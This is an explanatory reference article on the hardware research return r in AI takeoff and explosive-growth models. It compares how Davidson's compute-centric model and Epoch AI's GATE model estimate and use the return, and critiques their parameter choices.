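# Hardware research returns assumed in models of AI takeoff and explosive growth

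## What the hardware research return measures

The hardware research return, usually written r, measures how much computer chips improve when more research goes into them. It is the number of times FLOP per dollar, the arithmetic operations a chip can perform for each dollar spent on it, doubles when research input doubles. With an r of 1, doubling research input doubles FLOP per dollar, and with an r of 5, it doubles FLOP per dollar five times, a 32-fold increase.

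Economists estimate returns like this for whole economies and for single technologies, often to test whether ideas are getting harder to find. AI forecasters have since used the return for chips in models of AI takeoff and explosive growth. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing a modest share of human cognitive work to doing all of it, and explosive growth means world output growing by about 30% a year or more. Some of these models require a value for r, while others don't use one.

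### Why a takeoff model needs the number

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) treats AI progress as growth in effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. The physical computation in a training run is the dollars spent multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys. Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. In Davidson's example, spending grows at 30% a year, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithmic efficiency at 40%, so effective compute grows at 110%. These rates compound continuously, so effective compute roughly triples every year. If a fairly weak AI system takes 10^30 operations to train and one that can do every human cognitive task takes 10^36, the gap is a factor of a million, and developers cross it in about 13 years. If FLOP per dollar grew at 80% instead, they would cross it in a little over nine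 years, by a calculation made for this reference.

The forecast needs a growth rate for FLOP per dollar, and the easiest way to get one is to extrapolate from the past. Ajeya Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report, which Davidson set out to extend, assumes that FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years until it nears a maximum. This method doesn't use a research return, so it assumes that chips improve at the same pace however many people work on them.

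That matters a good deal once AI starts to do the research, because it creates a feedback loop in which AI improves chips, better chips run more or better AI, and that AI does more chip research. Davidson describes two paths through this loop. Better chips allow a bigger training run, which produces an AI that can take over more of the tasks in chip research. They also run more copies of existing AI systems, which puts more workers on each automated task. Much of this is close to simple arithmetic, since twice the FLOP per dollar buys twice the computation for the same money, and that runs about twice as many copies. The research return measures the step from research to better chips, which is harder to estimate because it can't be read off a budget. If that step is weak, each turn of the loop adds less than the one before.

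### The law of motion

Davidson's model and several others take the return from what economists call a semi-endogenous growth model. In a model of this type research drives progress, but each further gain costs more research than the last. Charles Jones introduced the framework in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies, and Nicholas Bloom and colleagues applied it to separate technologies in 2020. The research group Epoch AI uses it for chips in *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, where it takes this form:

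growth rate of H = θ · H^(−φ) · I^λ

H is FLOP per dollar. *GATE* instead counts the operations that a dollar's worth of hardware performs in a year, which changes only the units. I is the current year's research input, measured here as the real dollars that firms and governments spend on improving hardware. The growth rate is the yearly change in H divided by H. Three parameters connect H and I.

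The first is λ, the duplication exponent, which determines how much doing more research in a given year raises that year's progress. Doubling the research budget doubles the growth rate if λ = 1, but raises it by only about 41% (a factor of √2) if λ = 0.5. Economists call this diminishing return "stepping on toes". It occurs because researchers repeat one another's work and because some steps have to wait for others, however many people are available.

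The difficulty exponent φ sets how quickly further gains get harder as chips improve. With φ = 0.5, each doubling of FLOP per dollar divides the growth rate that a given budget produces by √2. A positive φ is called "fishing out" because the easiest improvements are found first. A negative φ would mean that progress makes further progress easier, but *GATE* allows only positive values for chips.

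The remaining parameter, θ, is a constant that makes the units work and sets the initial pace of improvement. Epoch AI has no separate evidence for its value. The group chooses the exponents, looks up current spending and current FLOP per dollar, and solves for the θ that reproduces today's rate of improvement. Two models with quite different exponents can therefore both match today's rate exactly and diverge only afterwards.

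Under this equation, if research spending stays constant, chips keep improving but more and more slowly. If spending doubles once and stays at the new level, the growth rate immediately rises by a factor of 2^λ, then falls back because the faster rise in H increases the difficulty term. To keep FLOP per dollar growing at a steady rate, research input must also keep growing.

### From the exponents to r

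How much growth in research does it take? For the growth rate of H to stay constant, the product H^(−φ) · I^λ has to stay constant, so the drag from the first factor must exactly cancel the push from the second. This happens when φ times the growth of H equals λ times the growth of I, or

growth of H = (λ/φ) × growth of I.

The ratio λ/φ is the hardware research return r. If annual research spending grows steadily at 5% and r is 5, FLOP per dollar grows at 25%.

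Integrating the law leads to the same ratio and also brings out the role of accumulated research. Multiply both sides by H^φ. The left side is then H^(φ−1) times the rate of change of H, which is the rate of change of H^φ/φ. Summing over time from 0 to t gives, for positive φ,

H(t)^φ = H(0)^φ + φ · θ · (accumulated I^λ from 0 to t).

If the starting point is early enough that H was negligible, the first term on the right drops out. FLOP per dollar is then proportional to the accumulated total of I^λ, raised to the power 1/φ. Davidson calls I^λ effective input, meaning a year's research adjusted for duplication. If I grows at a constant rate g, I^λ grows at λg, and its accumulated total eventually grows at that rate too. FLOP per dollar then grows at λg/φ.

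For example, if r = 5 and there is no duplication of research, so that λ = 1 and φ = 0.2, FLOP per dollar is proportional to the fifth power of cumulative research input. Doubling the cumulative input then multiplies FLOP per dollar by 2^5 = 32. If the world has so far put 100 units of research into chips, the next doubling of FLOP per dollar takes 14.9 more units, and the four after that take 17.1, 19.6, 22.5 and 25.9. These five amounts add up to 100, so together they double the cumulative input. Each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes about 15% more research than the last, because 2^(1/5) is about 1.149.

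For any other r (still with λ = 1), the factor is 2^(1/r). At r = 1 every doubling takes twice the effort of the one before, and at r = 0.5 it takes four times as much. A return of 5 is compatible with ideas getting harder to find, since each doubling still takes about 15% more effort than the last.

### Cumulative and annual input

Davidson defines r on cumulative research input, meaning all the effort spent on chips up to a given date, whereas the law of motion in *GATE* uses the input of a single year. If annual input has long grown at a constant rate, the cumulative total grows at the same rate, so the difference disappears. When the growth of spending changes, the two growth rates diverge, sometimes for a long time.

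In Davidson's forecast, for example, annual spending on chip research grows at about 5% until governments and large companies "wake up" to AI's value, and at about 17% afterwards. The cumulative total responds slowly because it includes decades of earlier research. A calculation for this reference, which assumes the total had always grown at 5% before the change, puts its growth at 8.4% after five years, 11.8% after ten and 15.7% after twenty. Multiplying r by 17% from the first day would therefore overstate chip progress for a decade or more, and Davidson warns of a lag of over ten years for this reason. A λ below 1 makes the lag longer.

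The distinction between annual and cumulative research also affects estimates of r, which are usually made by dividing the past growth of FLOP per dollar by the past growth of research input. By Davidson's figures, annual chip research has recently grown at about 4% a year and the cumulative total at about 6%, so dividing by annual instead of cumulative growth inflates the return by half.

The return also depends on how research input is measured. Davidson's estimate for recent graphics chips, an r of 5.2, refers to cumulative real dollars. Real salaries rise, so a dollar buys slightly less research each year. Davidson assumes that they rise by 2% a year when converting between dollars and people. If FLOP per dollar grows at 25% a year, research dollars at 5% and researchers therefore at 3%, the same history gives a return of 5 for each doubling of dollars and 8.3 for each doubling of researchers.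 Once machines do the research, the natural unit is cognitive work, whether human or artificial. *GATE* still uses dollars. It argues that total investment becomes a more relevant measure as AI replaces human labour, and that a user who still expects human bottlenecks can lower λ.

### One ratio in several notations

An older convention in economics defines φ differently. It writes the law for the absolute yearly change in H, as θ · H^φ · I^λ. Dividing by H to get a growth rate turns the exponent into φ − 1, so the older φ is one minus the φ of *GATE*. In the older convention, r = λ/(1 − φ). When λ = 1, this becomes the formula in Davidson's report, r = 1/(1 − φ).

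The two readings of φ differ in sign as well as size. In the older convention, a φ of 0.8 means that past progress makes each year's absolute improvement larger, although percentage gains still get harder, and it corresponds to an r of 5. In the *GATE* equation, the same 0.8 means that difficulty rises steeply, with an r of 1.25.

Other authors avoid the clash by writing β for the difficulty exponent. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses β in a law of the same form for software. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the ratio λ/β "returns to research" and traces it to Bloom and colleagues.

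| Convention | Growth rate of H | Return r | Exponent if r = 5 and λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | θ · H^(−φ) · I^λ | λ/φ | φ = 0.2 |
| Older economics | θ · H^(φ−1) · I^λ | λ/(1 − φ) | φ = 0.8 |
| β notation | θ · H^(−β) · I^λ | λ/β | β = 0.2 |

Another difference matters only when λ is below 1. Davidson applies r to accumulated effective input, after the discount for duplication, so this r equals 1/φ in the *GATE* notation, and the counterpart of λ/φ is r · λ. Davidson notes that the historical data constrain this product directly, so anyone who assumes more duplication has to raise r to compensate. Combining r from one model with λ from another can therefore count duplication twice, or not at all. From here on, r stands for λ/φ.

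### The acceleration threshold

Suppose that AI systems do all the chip research, that the money spent on running them is fixed, and that their algorithms have stopped improving. The amount of research then depends only on how much computation the money buys, so research input rises in proportion to FLOP per dollar. Write I = k · H, with k a constant, and put it into the law of motion:

growth rate of H = θ · k^λ · H^(λ−φ)

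The exponent λ − φ determines how the growth rate changes as chips get better. If λ exceeds φ, the growth rate rises. If λ is smaller than φ, each improvement still leads to the next, but more and more slowly. If the two are exactly equal, growth is exponential at a steady rate. Since λ > φ is the same condition as r > 1, a return of 1 is the threshold for acceleration in this simplest case. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reaches the same condition for software, with β in place of φ.

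Davidson explains the threshold for software by counting researchers, and the same reasoning applies to chips. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers need a year to double the total research ever done in their field. If r is above 1, FLOP per dollar more than doubles in that year, so the same budget can then run more than 2,000 researchers. Doubling the total again takes twice as much research, but more than twice as many researchers are doing it, so they finish in under a year.

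Above the threshold, the equation implies that FLOP per dollar becomes infinite after 1/((λ − φ) · g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. Because this is physically impossible, both Davidson and *GATE* cap FLOP per dollar at a maximum set by physical limits, and progress halts as chips approach it. Progress can still be fast when the return is below 1. In one of Davidson's software examples, r is 0.5, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. If the fastest doubling took a week, a further sixteenfold improvement would follow within 30 weeks.

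The assumption that research input rises in proportion to H also fails for real chip research, because some of that research needs laboratories, test equipment and trial production, which AI labour cannot replace. Davidson gives this physical capital a fixed share α of the research process, with a best guess of 0.3. If the stock of equipment stays constant, research input rises only as H^(1−α), and the condition for acceleration becomes r · (1 − α) > 1. With α = 0.3, the return r must exceed about 1.43.

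Manufacturing also delays and slows the acceleration, though it does not change the threshold in the equations above. A better algorithm can run immediately on all existing chips, but a better chip design improves only the chips made after it. The computation available for research therefore lags behind the best FLOP per dollar on sale until new chips replace the old stock. Improving algorithms or growing budgets, on the other hand, can help acceleration by adding to research input, and Davidson points out that hardware and software together can accelerate even when neither would alone.

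The threshold depends on the ratio of λ to φ, but the pace beyond it depends on the difference between them. Two models with the same r of 5 can therefore imply different paces, as when one has λ = 1 and φ = 0.2 and the other has λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.08. Data from steady growth can't be used to distinguish them, because only the ratio can be measured under steady growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the return outside steady growth as future work.

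### The models compared

Besides Davidson's model and *GATE*, the comparison covers forecasts in the style of Bio Anchors and two bodies of work that use research returns for somewhat different questions. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a self-described rough research note, is about how the pace of progress changes after AI has replaced human researchers. The explosive-growth literature is about economic output and includes *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, an April 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper on feedback loops between fields of innovation.

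| Model family | What drives FLOP per dollar | Research input |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson's compute-centric model | A return r that falls towards zero near the hardware ceiling | Cumulative; real dollars in the historical estimate, then human and AI work plus equipment |
| *GATE* | Separate exponents λ and φ, with a hardware ceiling | Annual, in real dollars |
| Forethought | A return to chip research, compared with the acceleration threshold | Research by AI after full automation |
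| Explosive-growth literature | Returns to research in the whole economy or in linked fields, not always with chips as a separate field | Varies by paper |
| Fixed-trend forecasts such as Bio Anchors | A set doubling time, up to a maximum | None |

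## Davidson's compute-centric model and its estimate of 5.2

The forecasts in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* come from a simulation called the Full Takeoff Model. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, published the report. Epoch AI wrote the simulation's code and, in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, introduced a website where visitors can run the simulation with their own parameters.

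The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* describes a simulation with three core production functions, which are formulas for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. They cover goods and services, hardware research and software research, and each takes in capital, labour, effective compute and a level of automation. The hardware function yields one year's research input, which the model adds to the cumulative total. The return r converts growth in that total into growth in FLOP per dollar. Better chips then raise effective compute, which enters all three functions at the next step.

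Davidson treats FLOP per dollar as the performance of a chip and counts the number of chips separately, so only research can improve FLOP per dollar. This simplification leaves out the effect of a rush to buy AI chips, which would raise their price and lower FLOP per dollar for a while.

### Four estimates of the return

Davidson estimates r by dividing the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by the growth rate of cumulative research spending. For spending, he takes Bloom and colleagues' figures for semiconductor research, extends them past 2015 using recent growth rates, adjusts them for inflation and adds up the years. For FLOP per dollar, he uses values for 1970, 2008 and 2018 from an appendix to Bio Anchors, and Epoch AI's 2006 to 2022 data on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI training. The last column below was calculated for this reference.

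| Period | Growth of cumulative research | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Return r | Extra research for each further doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 7.9% | 53% | 6.7 | 11% |
| 1970–2008 | 8.5% | 61% | 7.1 | 10% |
| 2008–2018 | 5.4% | 23% | 4.3 | 17% |
| GPUs, 2006–2022 | 5.4% | 28% | 5.2 | 14% |

After 2008, FLOP per dollar doubled about every three years instead of every fourteen months, partly because research spending also grew more slowly. If the return had stayed at 7.1, growth of 5.4% a year in cumulative research spending would have produced growth of about 38% a year in FLOP per dollar. The actual figure was 23%. By this report's calculation, slower growth in research accounts for roughly 60% of the slowdown in chip improvement, and a fall in the return accounts for the rest.

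Davidson acknowledges that his equation predicts only some of the slowdown. He still counts this in its favour, because extending the old trend would have predicted none. That seems fair as a comparison of methods, but the unpredicted part of the slowdown also means that r was not constant over the period he fits.

Davidson takes the GPU figure, 5.2, as his median estimate of the current return. It lies between the recent estimate for chips in general and the higher long-run estimates. He thinks the true value could be higher, because the return might recover towards its long-run level, or lower, because it might already be worse than in 2008–2018. GPUs are also the relevant product for a forecast about AI. But the GPU row uses the same 5.4% research growth as the row above it, so the difference between 4.3 and 5.2 comes entirely from the chip data. It also compares progress in one kind of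 chip with research on all semiconductors, and counting different research could change the result.

In the simulation, 5.2 is the median of a distribution. The code for Epoch AI's *Full Takeoff Model* gives each parameter an aggressive, a best-guess and a conservative value, which represent the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Davidson's best guess for the return to software research is 1.25, with bounds of 0.8 and 5. His best guess for hardware is therefore about four times his best guess for software, and higher than the aggressive software value.

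### Spending after "wake up"

With an r of 5.2, the forecast for chips depends on how fast research spending grows. If annual spending kept rising at about 5%, growth in FLOP per dollar would settle at 26% a year, a little below the recent GPU trend. If spending rose at 4%, growth would settle at about 21%. At these rates of spending growth, the model predicts that chip progress will continue to slow through the 2020s.

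Davidson argues that governments, technology companies and militaries will at some point "wake up" to the fact that advanced AI could produce tens of trillions of dollars a year. This would happen at the latest when AI is producing that much, and probably earlier, once demonstrations make the prospect obvious. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* gives his guess for the date as around 2034 and calls it far too conservative in hindsight.

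In the model, real spending on chip research then grows about 17% a year. Davidson calls his numbers for this period wild guesses backed by weakly relevant data, and the precedents vary widely. American spending on defence research grew 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, spending on civilian research grew 17% a year from 1950 to 1966, and spending on space research grew 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. Among chip companies, research spending between 2016 and 2021 grew 17% a year at ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, and 19% at Nvidia. At the manufacturer TSMC it grew only 4 to 5% a year, though capital spending there rose much faster.

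Davidson would be surprised by annual growth below 8%, which is not unusual for a research field in ordinary times, or above 35%, which would mean doubling the whole semiconductor research field in two years. The limit is how fast the field can absorb people, many of whom he expects to come from physics, finance and other parts of materials science. Money should not be an obstacle. A developer about to spend $1 trillion on computation for a training run could sensibly pay $500 billion for research that doubled FLOP per dollar, and the entire industry was spending about $70 billion a year on research when he wrote.

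Spending on chip research grows at 17% a year until it reaches 3% of world output, about $2.5 trillion at the time of the report. That is roughly 35 times the starting level and would take about 20 years to reach. Davidson derives the cap from a rough ratio of chip revenue ($550 billion) to research spending ($70 billion), which he gives as six. He reasons that if revenue rose toward $30 trillion, research would rise toward $5 trillion, then halves this because the world spends only about $2 trillion on research of every kind. The ratio is closer to eight, which would give $3.8 trillion before the halving. The difference probably matters little, since a takeoff that lasts a few years would end long before human spending reached the cap.

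### The lag in cumulative research

If cumulative research grew 17% a year, FLOP per dollar would grow 88% a year (5.2 × 17%) and double about every nine months. Cumulative research responds slowly, so FLOP per dollar takes more than ten years to approach this growth rate.

The table below gives this reference's own calculations, which assume that research spending always grew at 5% before "wake up", that r stays at 5.2, and that researchers never duplicate each other's work. The last three columns show how many times better chips become.

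| Years after "wake up" | Growth of FLOP per dollar that year | Improvement so far | If spending had stayed at 5% growth | If the 88% rate applied from day one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6 | 3.7 | 83 |
| 10 | 61% | 79 | 13 | 6,900 |
| 20 | 82% | 120,000 | 180 | 48 million |

After five years of heavy investment, chips are only about 50% better than they would have been anyway. Takeoff lasts three to five years in Davidson's central results, so human spending on chip research has little time to affect it. Open Philanthropy's summary of the report shows an effect in the same direction. A simple calculation that includes only human investment, with growth rates close to their eventual levels, gives a takeoff of about eight years. The full simulation, still without AI automation, gives about 12 years because it includes the delay between investment and better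 chips, and other complications.

Davidson suspects that the model is too cautious here, because it allows spending to grow faster but not to jump suddenly. A jump would shorten the lag considerably. If cumulative spending has long grown at 5% a year, the current year's spending is a twentieth of the total. Tripling that year's spending overnight would immediately raise the total's growth rate to 15%, and that of FLOP per dollar to 78%. But the industry might not be able to find three times as many competent researchers in a year, and Davidson's own upper bound of 35% suggests that he doubts it could.

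### The parallelisation penalty

The model also discounts research done at the same time. It raises each year's hardware research input to a power, the λ in the law of motion, before adding it to the cumulative total. Davidson calls this power the parallelisation penalty, and its best-guess value is 0.7. At that value, doubling a year's research increases its contribution to the total by only 62%, and ten times the research contributes five times as much.

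The historical data already reflect any duplication, so a λ of 0.7 leaves the overall return at 5.2. The return on discounted research must therefore rise to 5.2 / 0.7, or about 7.4, which is a φ of about 0.135 in *GATE*'s notation. Applying the 0.7 while keeping 5.2 as the return on discounted research would reduce the overall return to 3.6 and imply GPU progress of about 20% a year for 2006–2022, when the actual rate was 28%.

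The penalty lengthens the lag after a sudden increase in research. Under the assumptions of the last table, a λ of 0.7 reduces the improvement in the first ten years from 79-fold to about 46-fold, though growth still eventually approaches 88%.

Critics disagree about the value of λ. One argument for a much heavier penalty is that AI and chips attract rival firms and governments, who keep their results secret and repeat one another's work. Others have replied that secrecy and competing national programmes are normal in research, so the historical average already reflects them. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years in the model's best-guess scenario, from 2040 to 2045. This delay can't be interpreted without knowing whether the return on discounted research stayed at 7.4 when λ was lowered. The overall return drops to about 0.74, below the acceleration threshold,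 if it did, but stays at 5.2 if the return on discounted research rose to compensate.

A different objection is that the penalty applies equally to all extra research. Suppose an AI system takes over half of each engineer's work, so the same number of engineers finish in half the time. Nobody new is working in parallel, so there is no obvious reason for more duplication, yet the gain in the model is 62% rather than 100%. The objection also applies to AI systems that share what they learn almost instantly. On this view, the penalty is based on experience with human researchers and leads the model to understate what AI would add.

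Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* gives a reason to expect slower progress. It accepts that standard models include diminishing returns to research, but argues that they leave out how quickly technology increases the amount of research we can usefully do in parallel. This could matter because the power of 0.7 discounts extra research but never makes it useless, so a millionfold increase in one year's effort still yields about 16,000 times the progress. That is hard to believe for chips, because a trial production run takes a fixed amount of time. Davidson's model deals with the problem only indirectly, by making part of the research depend on equipment.

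### How AI enters chip research

The 17% covers human researchers and ordinary equipment. AI's contribution is separate. In the simplified version that Davidson uses to explain the model, the research input in a given year is

I = K^α · L^((1−α)(1−f)) · C^((1−α)f)

Here K is laboratory and test equipment, L is the number of human researchers and C is the effective compute used to run AI for chip research. The equipment share α is 0.3, and f is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI has automated. C drops out of the formula when f is 0, because humans do all the cognitive work, and L drops out when f is 1.

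In the model, automating a task requires two things. Developers must have completed a training run large enough to produce an AI that can do the task, and there must be enough computation to run that AI in place of everyone who currently does it. For chip research, the timing nearly always depends on the first condition, because the field is small. This is why Davidson isn't troubled that the model starts with 16 million people in hardware research, which he says is 10 to 100 times too many.

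The exponents also determine how fast research input grows. Each input contributes its own growth rate multiplied by its exponent, so AI adds 0.7 × f × the growth rate of C. Davidson uses a rough figure of 100% a year for the growth of effective compute. At that rate, AI's contribution overtakes the 17% growth of human research once f reaches about a quarter. According to a calculation made for this reference, if equipment and researchers both grow at 17%, total research input grows at about 32% a year with a quarter of cognitive tasks automated, 46% with half and 75% with all of them. The later figures are too low, because effective compute would be growing faster by then.

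The actual simulation uses a production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES). In the simplified version, enough growth in one input can always make up for the lack of another, but in the CES version the tasks that AI can't yet do limit total output more and more as the automated tasks speed up. AI therefore has to automate somewhat more than a quarter of the work before it dominates. Some research tasks also depend permanently on physical computation, and better algorithms don't help with those. Davidson makes these bottlenecks weaker in research than in the wider economy because he thinks billions of copies of the brightest minds, running at a hundred times human speed, could accelerate research enormously but would find it much harder to supply people with more goods and services using existing technology.

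Once AI can do all the cognitive work, how quickly FLOP per dollar first doubles depends on the number of AI researchers. If a doubling requires a million researcher-years and the available chips can run two million AI researchers, the doubling takes six months. The model also assumes that each AI researcher is about 60 times as productive as a human one, since it doesn't sleep, runs faster and can be a copy of the best researcher. Davidson expects the first doubling to take months or less, unless a shortage of equipment slows it down.

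Later doublings come faster if r · (1 − α) exceeds the acceleration threshold of 1. With r at 5.2 and an equipment share (α) of 0.3, it is about 3.6. Davidson says that chips would pass the threshold "comfortably", though he adds that r may be lower by then. The 5.2 affects the model's long-run behaviour mainly by providing this margin. The value of r could fall by more than 70% before the conclusion changed, and an r of 4.3 or 7.1 would lead to the same conclusion.

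*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* reruns the model with newer data on AI progress. In its central scenario, FLOP per dollar rises about 10,000-fold in the two years around full automation, and the efficiency of algorithms rises by a factor of between one and ten million. At a constant return of 5.2, and ignoring duplication, a 10,000-fold gain requires cumulative research to grow almost sixfold. AI would therefore have to do nearly five times as much chip research in those two years as people had done in the whole history of the industry.

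### Extrapolating towards physical limits

One objection to a forecast that chips will improve 10,000-fold is that current technology is running out of room, because transistors can only get so small. Davidson did not investigate how much further the current approach can go or which alternatives look promising. Instead, he extends the observed relationship between research and results, a method he calls an "outside view".

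Davidson concedes that a closer look at the engineering might show his forecast to be too high, but gives reasons to doubt that it is. An r of 5.2 already means that each doubling takes more research than the last, as one would expect near the end of a line of technology. The model also lowers r towards zero as FLOP per dollar approaches its physical maximum, so difficulty rises faster than the historical data alone would imply. Progress might also speed up if a new kind of hardware replaces the present one.

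The first two points show that the model includes diminishing returns, but engineers would object that they don't show it includes the right amount between today's chips and the ones in use when AI takes over the research. The return fell from 7.1 to 4.3 within the historical record, and a further drop of that size by the time of full automation would not be surprising. A new paradigm is possible, but Davidson offers no evidence about how likely or how fast it would be.

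Some readers doubted the whole approach, arguing that growth models of this type have little empirical support. Davidson accepts that someone might reasonably distrust any attempt to predict technology from research spending. But he argues that the obvious alternative, extending past trends, fails when research grows much faster than before. His equation matches the trend if research keeps growing at its old rate, and departs from it only when research grows faster. This is probably his strongest argument for the method, though it supports the direction of the correction better than its size.

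### Other objections to the hardware model

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside reviewer disputes how the model combines chips with algorithms. Davidson multiplies the two, so a better algorithm gives the same proportional gain at any scale. The reviewer cites measurements on two neural network designs, the older LSTM and the transformer used in today's language models. Transformers' errors fell faster as computation increased, and an LSTM needed computation that grew as the 1.18th power of a transformer's to match it. If training runs grew from 10^24 to 10^36 operations, a fixed multiplier would underestimate the transformer's advantage by a factor of about 150.

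This doesn't affect the estimate of r, which concerns only FLOP per dollar, but it makes better chips more valuable. According to a calculation made for this report, the 5.2 doublings from doubling research would be worth about 6.1 doublings of effective compute in LSTM terms. The evidence is a single comparison between two designs, and the reviewer's claim that similar changes will come every five to ten years is a guess.

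The reviewer also objects that the model ignores delays in putting AI to use. Growth can keep accelerating only if the gap between inventing something and using it shrinks towards zero, so a minimum gap would make the acceleration level off. The model does include such a gap for chips. A new design takes a year to reach the market in the best-guess case, no time in the aggressive case, and two and a half years in the conservative case, roughly the time it takes to build a chip factory. After that, manufacturers still need months or years to produce enough of the new chips to make up much of the world's computation.

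That may still be too quick. A rapid series of new designs could require new factories to build the machines used in chip factories, and suppliers such as ASML would have to expand before TSMC could. Davidson agreed when a reader raised this. He explained that the one-year figure is an average over designs that existing production lines can make and designs that need new ones. A high r matters less if the improved chips arrive after the takeoff is over, and Davidson also agreed that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

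Finally, the reviewer asks for validation, for instance by starting the model in 2012 and comparing its output with what happened over the following decade. The four-period table allows a crude test of the hardware equation. With the return fitted to 1970–2008, the equation overpredicts the growth of FLOP per dollar in 2008–2018 by about two-thirds.

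## Epoch AI's GATE model and its lower return on spending

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) takes its estimate of the hardware research return from Davidson, but the exponents in its technical paper imply a return of about 1.8 for each doubling of research dollars, compared with Davidson's 5.2. The difference comes from an adjustment for the rising cost of researchers. Epoch AI may have applied this adjustment to a figure that already included it.

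### A planner who sets the research budget

In Davidson's simulation, human spending on chip research grows at rates Davidson chose, whereas in GATE a "social planner" chooses the spending. The planner, a standard device in economics, is an imaginary decision-maker who runs the whole economy to make the average household as well off as possible over the long run. Every year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, AI chips, hardware research and software research.

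The planner also divides the world's AI computation between training and running AI systems. Training lets AI automate more tasks, and the running systems act as "digital workers" on tasks AI can already do. These workers raise output, and part of the extra output can pay for more chips and research.

AI therefore affects chip research in GATE only through money. GATE has a single budget for hardware research, in dollars, and applies the same λ and φ to it before and after AI can do the work. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes both GATE and Davidson's model as splitting hardware and software research into many tasks, which fits Davidson's model but not GATE's treatment of hardware research.

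The planner can also multiply this budget immediately, because GATE adds a cost for rapidly expanding the stock of chips or ordinary capital but not for rapidly expanding research. A low λ is the only way the model can represent a shortage of chip engineers.

### Where the default values come from

| Parameter | Default | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplication exponent λ | 0.14 | 0.0625 to 1 | 0.4 from a chess program, times 0.35 |
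| Difficulty exponent φ | 0.0769 | 0.01 to 1 | 0.4 divided by Davidson's 5.2 |
| Initial hardware research spending | $100 billion a year | $10 billion to $1 trillion | Company budgets, extrapolated |
| Initial growth of FLOP per dollar | 27.5% a year | Doubling every 2 to 3 years | Recent trend |
| Initial operations per dollar per year | 10^18 | 10^17 to 10^19 | Price and speed of Nvidia's H100 chip |
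| Hardware ceiling, in the same units | 10^23 | 10^21 to 10^25 | Energy efficiency limits |

Epoch AI extrapolates its spending figure from the research budgets of five companies. In 2022 Intel spent $17.5 billion, while TSMC, Nvidia, AMD and ASML each spent between $3.4 billion and $5.5 billion. Epoch AI assumes that about 100 firms do significant hardware research and that their budgets follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest budget is half the largest, the third is a third of it, and so on. The total comes to about $90 billion, which Epoch AI rounds up.

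An error in this total wouldn't change the initial rate of chip progress, because θ adjusts to match it. But it would change how much research spending can grow. At $100 billion, hardware research takes less than 0.1% of world output, so the planner could increase it a hundredfold and still have more than 90% of output left.

Epoch AI bases the ceiling on its estimate that processors using today's transistor technology could perform at most about 5 × 10^15 operations per joule. If electricity falls to a cent per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys roughly 10^24 operations. Spreading these over ten years of use gives 10^23 a year, or 100,000 times the starting level. Epoch AI notes that other limits might stop progress earlier.

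This calculation also mixes two levels of numerical precision. The limit of 5 × 10^15 is for 4-bit operations, but the H100's speed in the starting value is for 16-bit operations, which take more energy. Epoch AI's own conversion puts the 16-bit limit at about 3 × 10^14 operations per joule. With that figure, the same steps give a ceiling only about 10,000 times the starting level, by this report's calculation. The range in the table includes this lower ceiling.

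### The two numbers behind λ

The λ of 0.14 is the product of 0.4 and 0.35. The 0.4 measures how strongly human labour in a given period affects progress. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated it for Stockfish, a chess program, in their 2024 work on the returns to software research. Epoch AI says that it relies on this value only weakly, and that Stockfish had by far the best data. GATE uses the same value for chips.

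Chess software is very different from chip hardware, so the Stockfish value could be too high or too low for chips. Developers can test a change to Stockfish on ordinary computers, while chip engineers often have to wait for trial production, so adding people to chip research might help less. But chip research covers design, materials, lithography and packaging, so it may have more problems that people can work on at the same time. Davidson's best guess for chips is 0.7, which is much higher than the Stockfish value.

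The 0.35 is the elasticity of research labour with respect to research spending, so 1% more spending produces about 0.35% more labour. Doubling the budget yields only 27% more labour, because each unit of labour then costs 57% more. According to Epoch AI's online documentation, the factor accounts for "price effects". Neither the documentation nor the technical paper cites evidence for the value. Epoch AI's range runs from 0.25 to 1, where 1 means that extra spending has no effect on the price of labour.

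With λ at 0.14, doubling research spending raises the growth rate of FLOP per dollar by 10%, and increasing spending a hundredfold slightly less than doubles it.

### From 5.2 to 1.8

Epoch AI gets φ by dividing 0.4 by Davidson's return of 5.2, which gives 0.0769, and uses it with the reduced λ of 0.14. The ratio of λ to φ is about 1.8, which is 5.2 multiplied by 0.35. Epoch AI doesn't state this ratio, so it is inferred here from the published exponents. Putting both exponents into the law of motion with the other defaults gives the published θ of 0.192, so the paper does use them together.

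The problem is that Epoch AI applied a labour-to-dollars conversion to a return already measured in dollars. Since 0.4 is an exponent on labour, dividing it by 5.2 gives a suitable φ only if 5.2 is the return for each doubling of research labour. Multiplying λ by 0.35 would then convert that return to dollars. But Davidson fitted 5.2 to the growth of real research dollars, as stated in Epoch AI's documentation.

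GATE's return of 1.8 would predict that FLOP per dollar for GPUs grew only about 10% a year between 2006 and 2022, but it actually grew 28% a year. To keep chips improving at GATE's initial rate of 27.5%, research spending would have to grow by about 15% a year, compared with 5.3% under Davidson's return. These are calculations made for this report.

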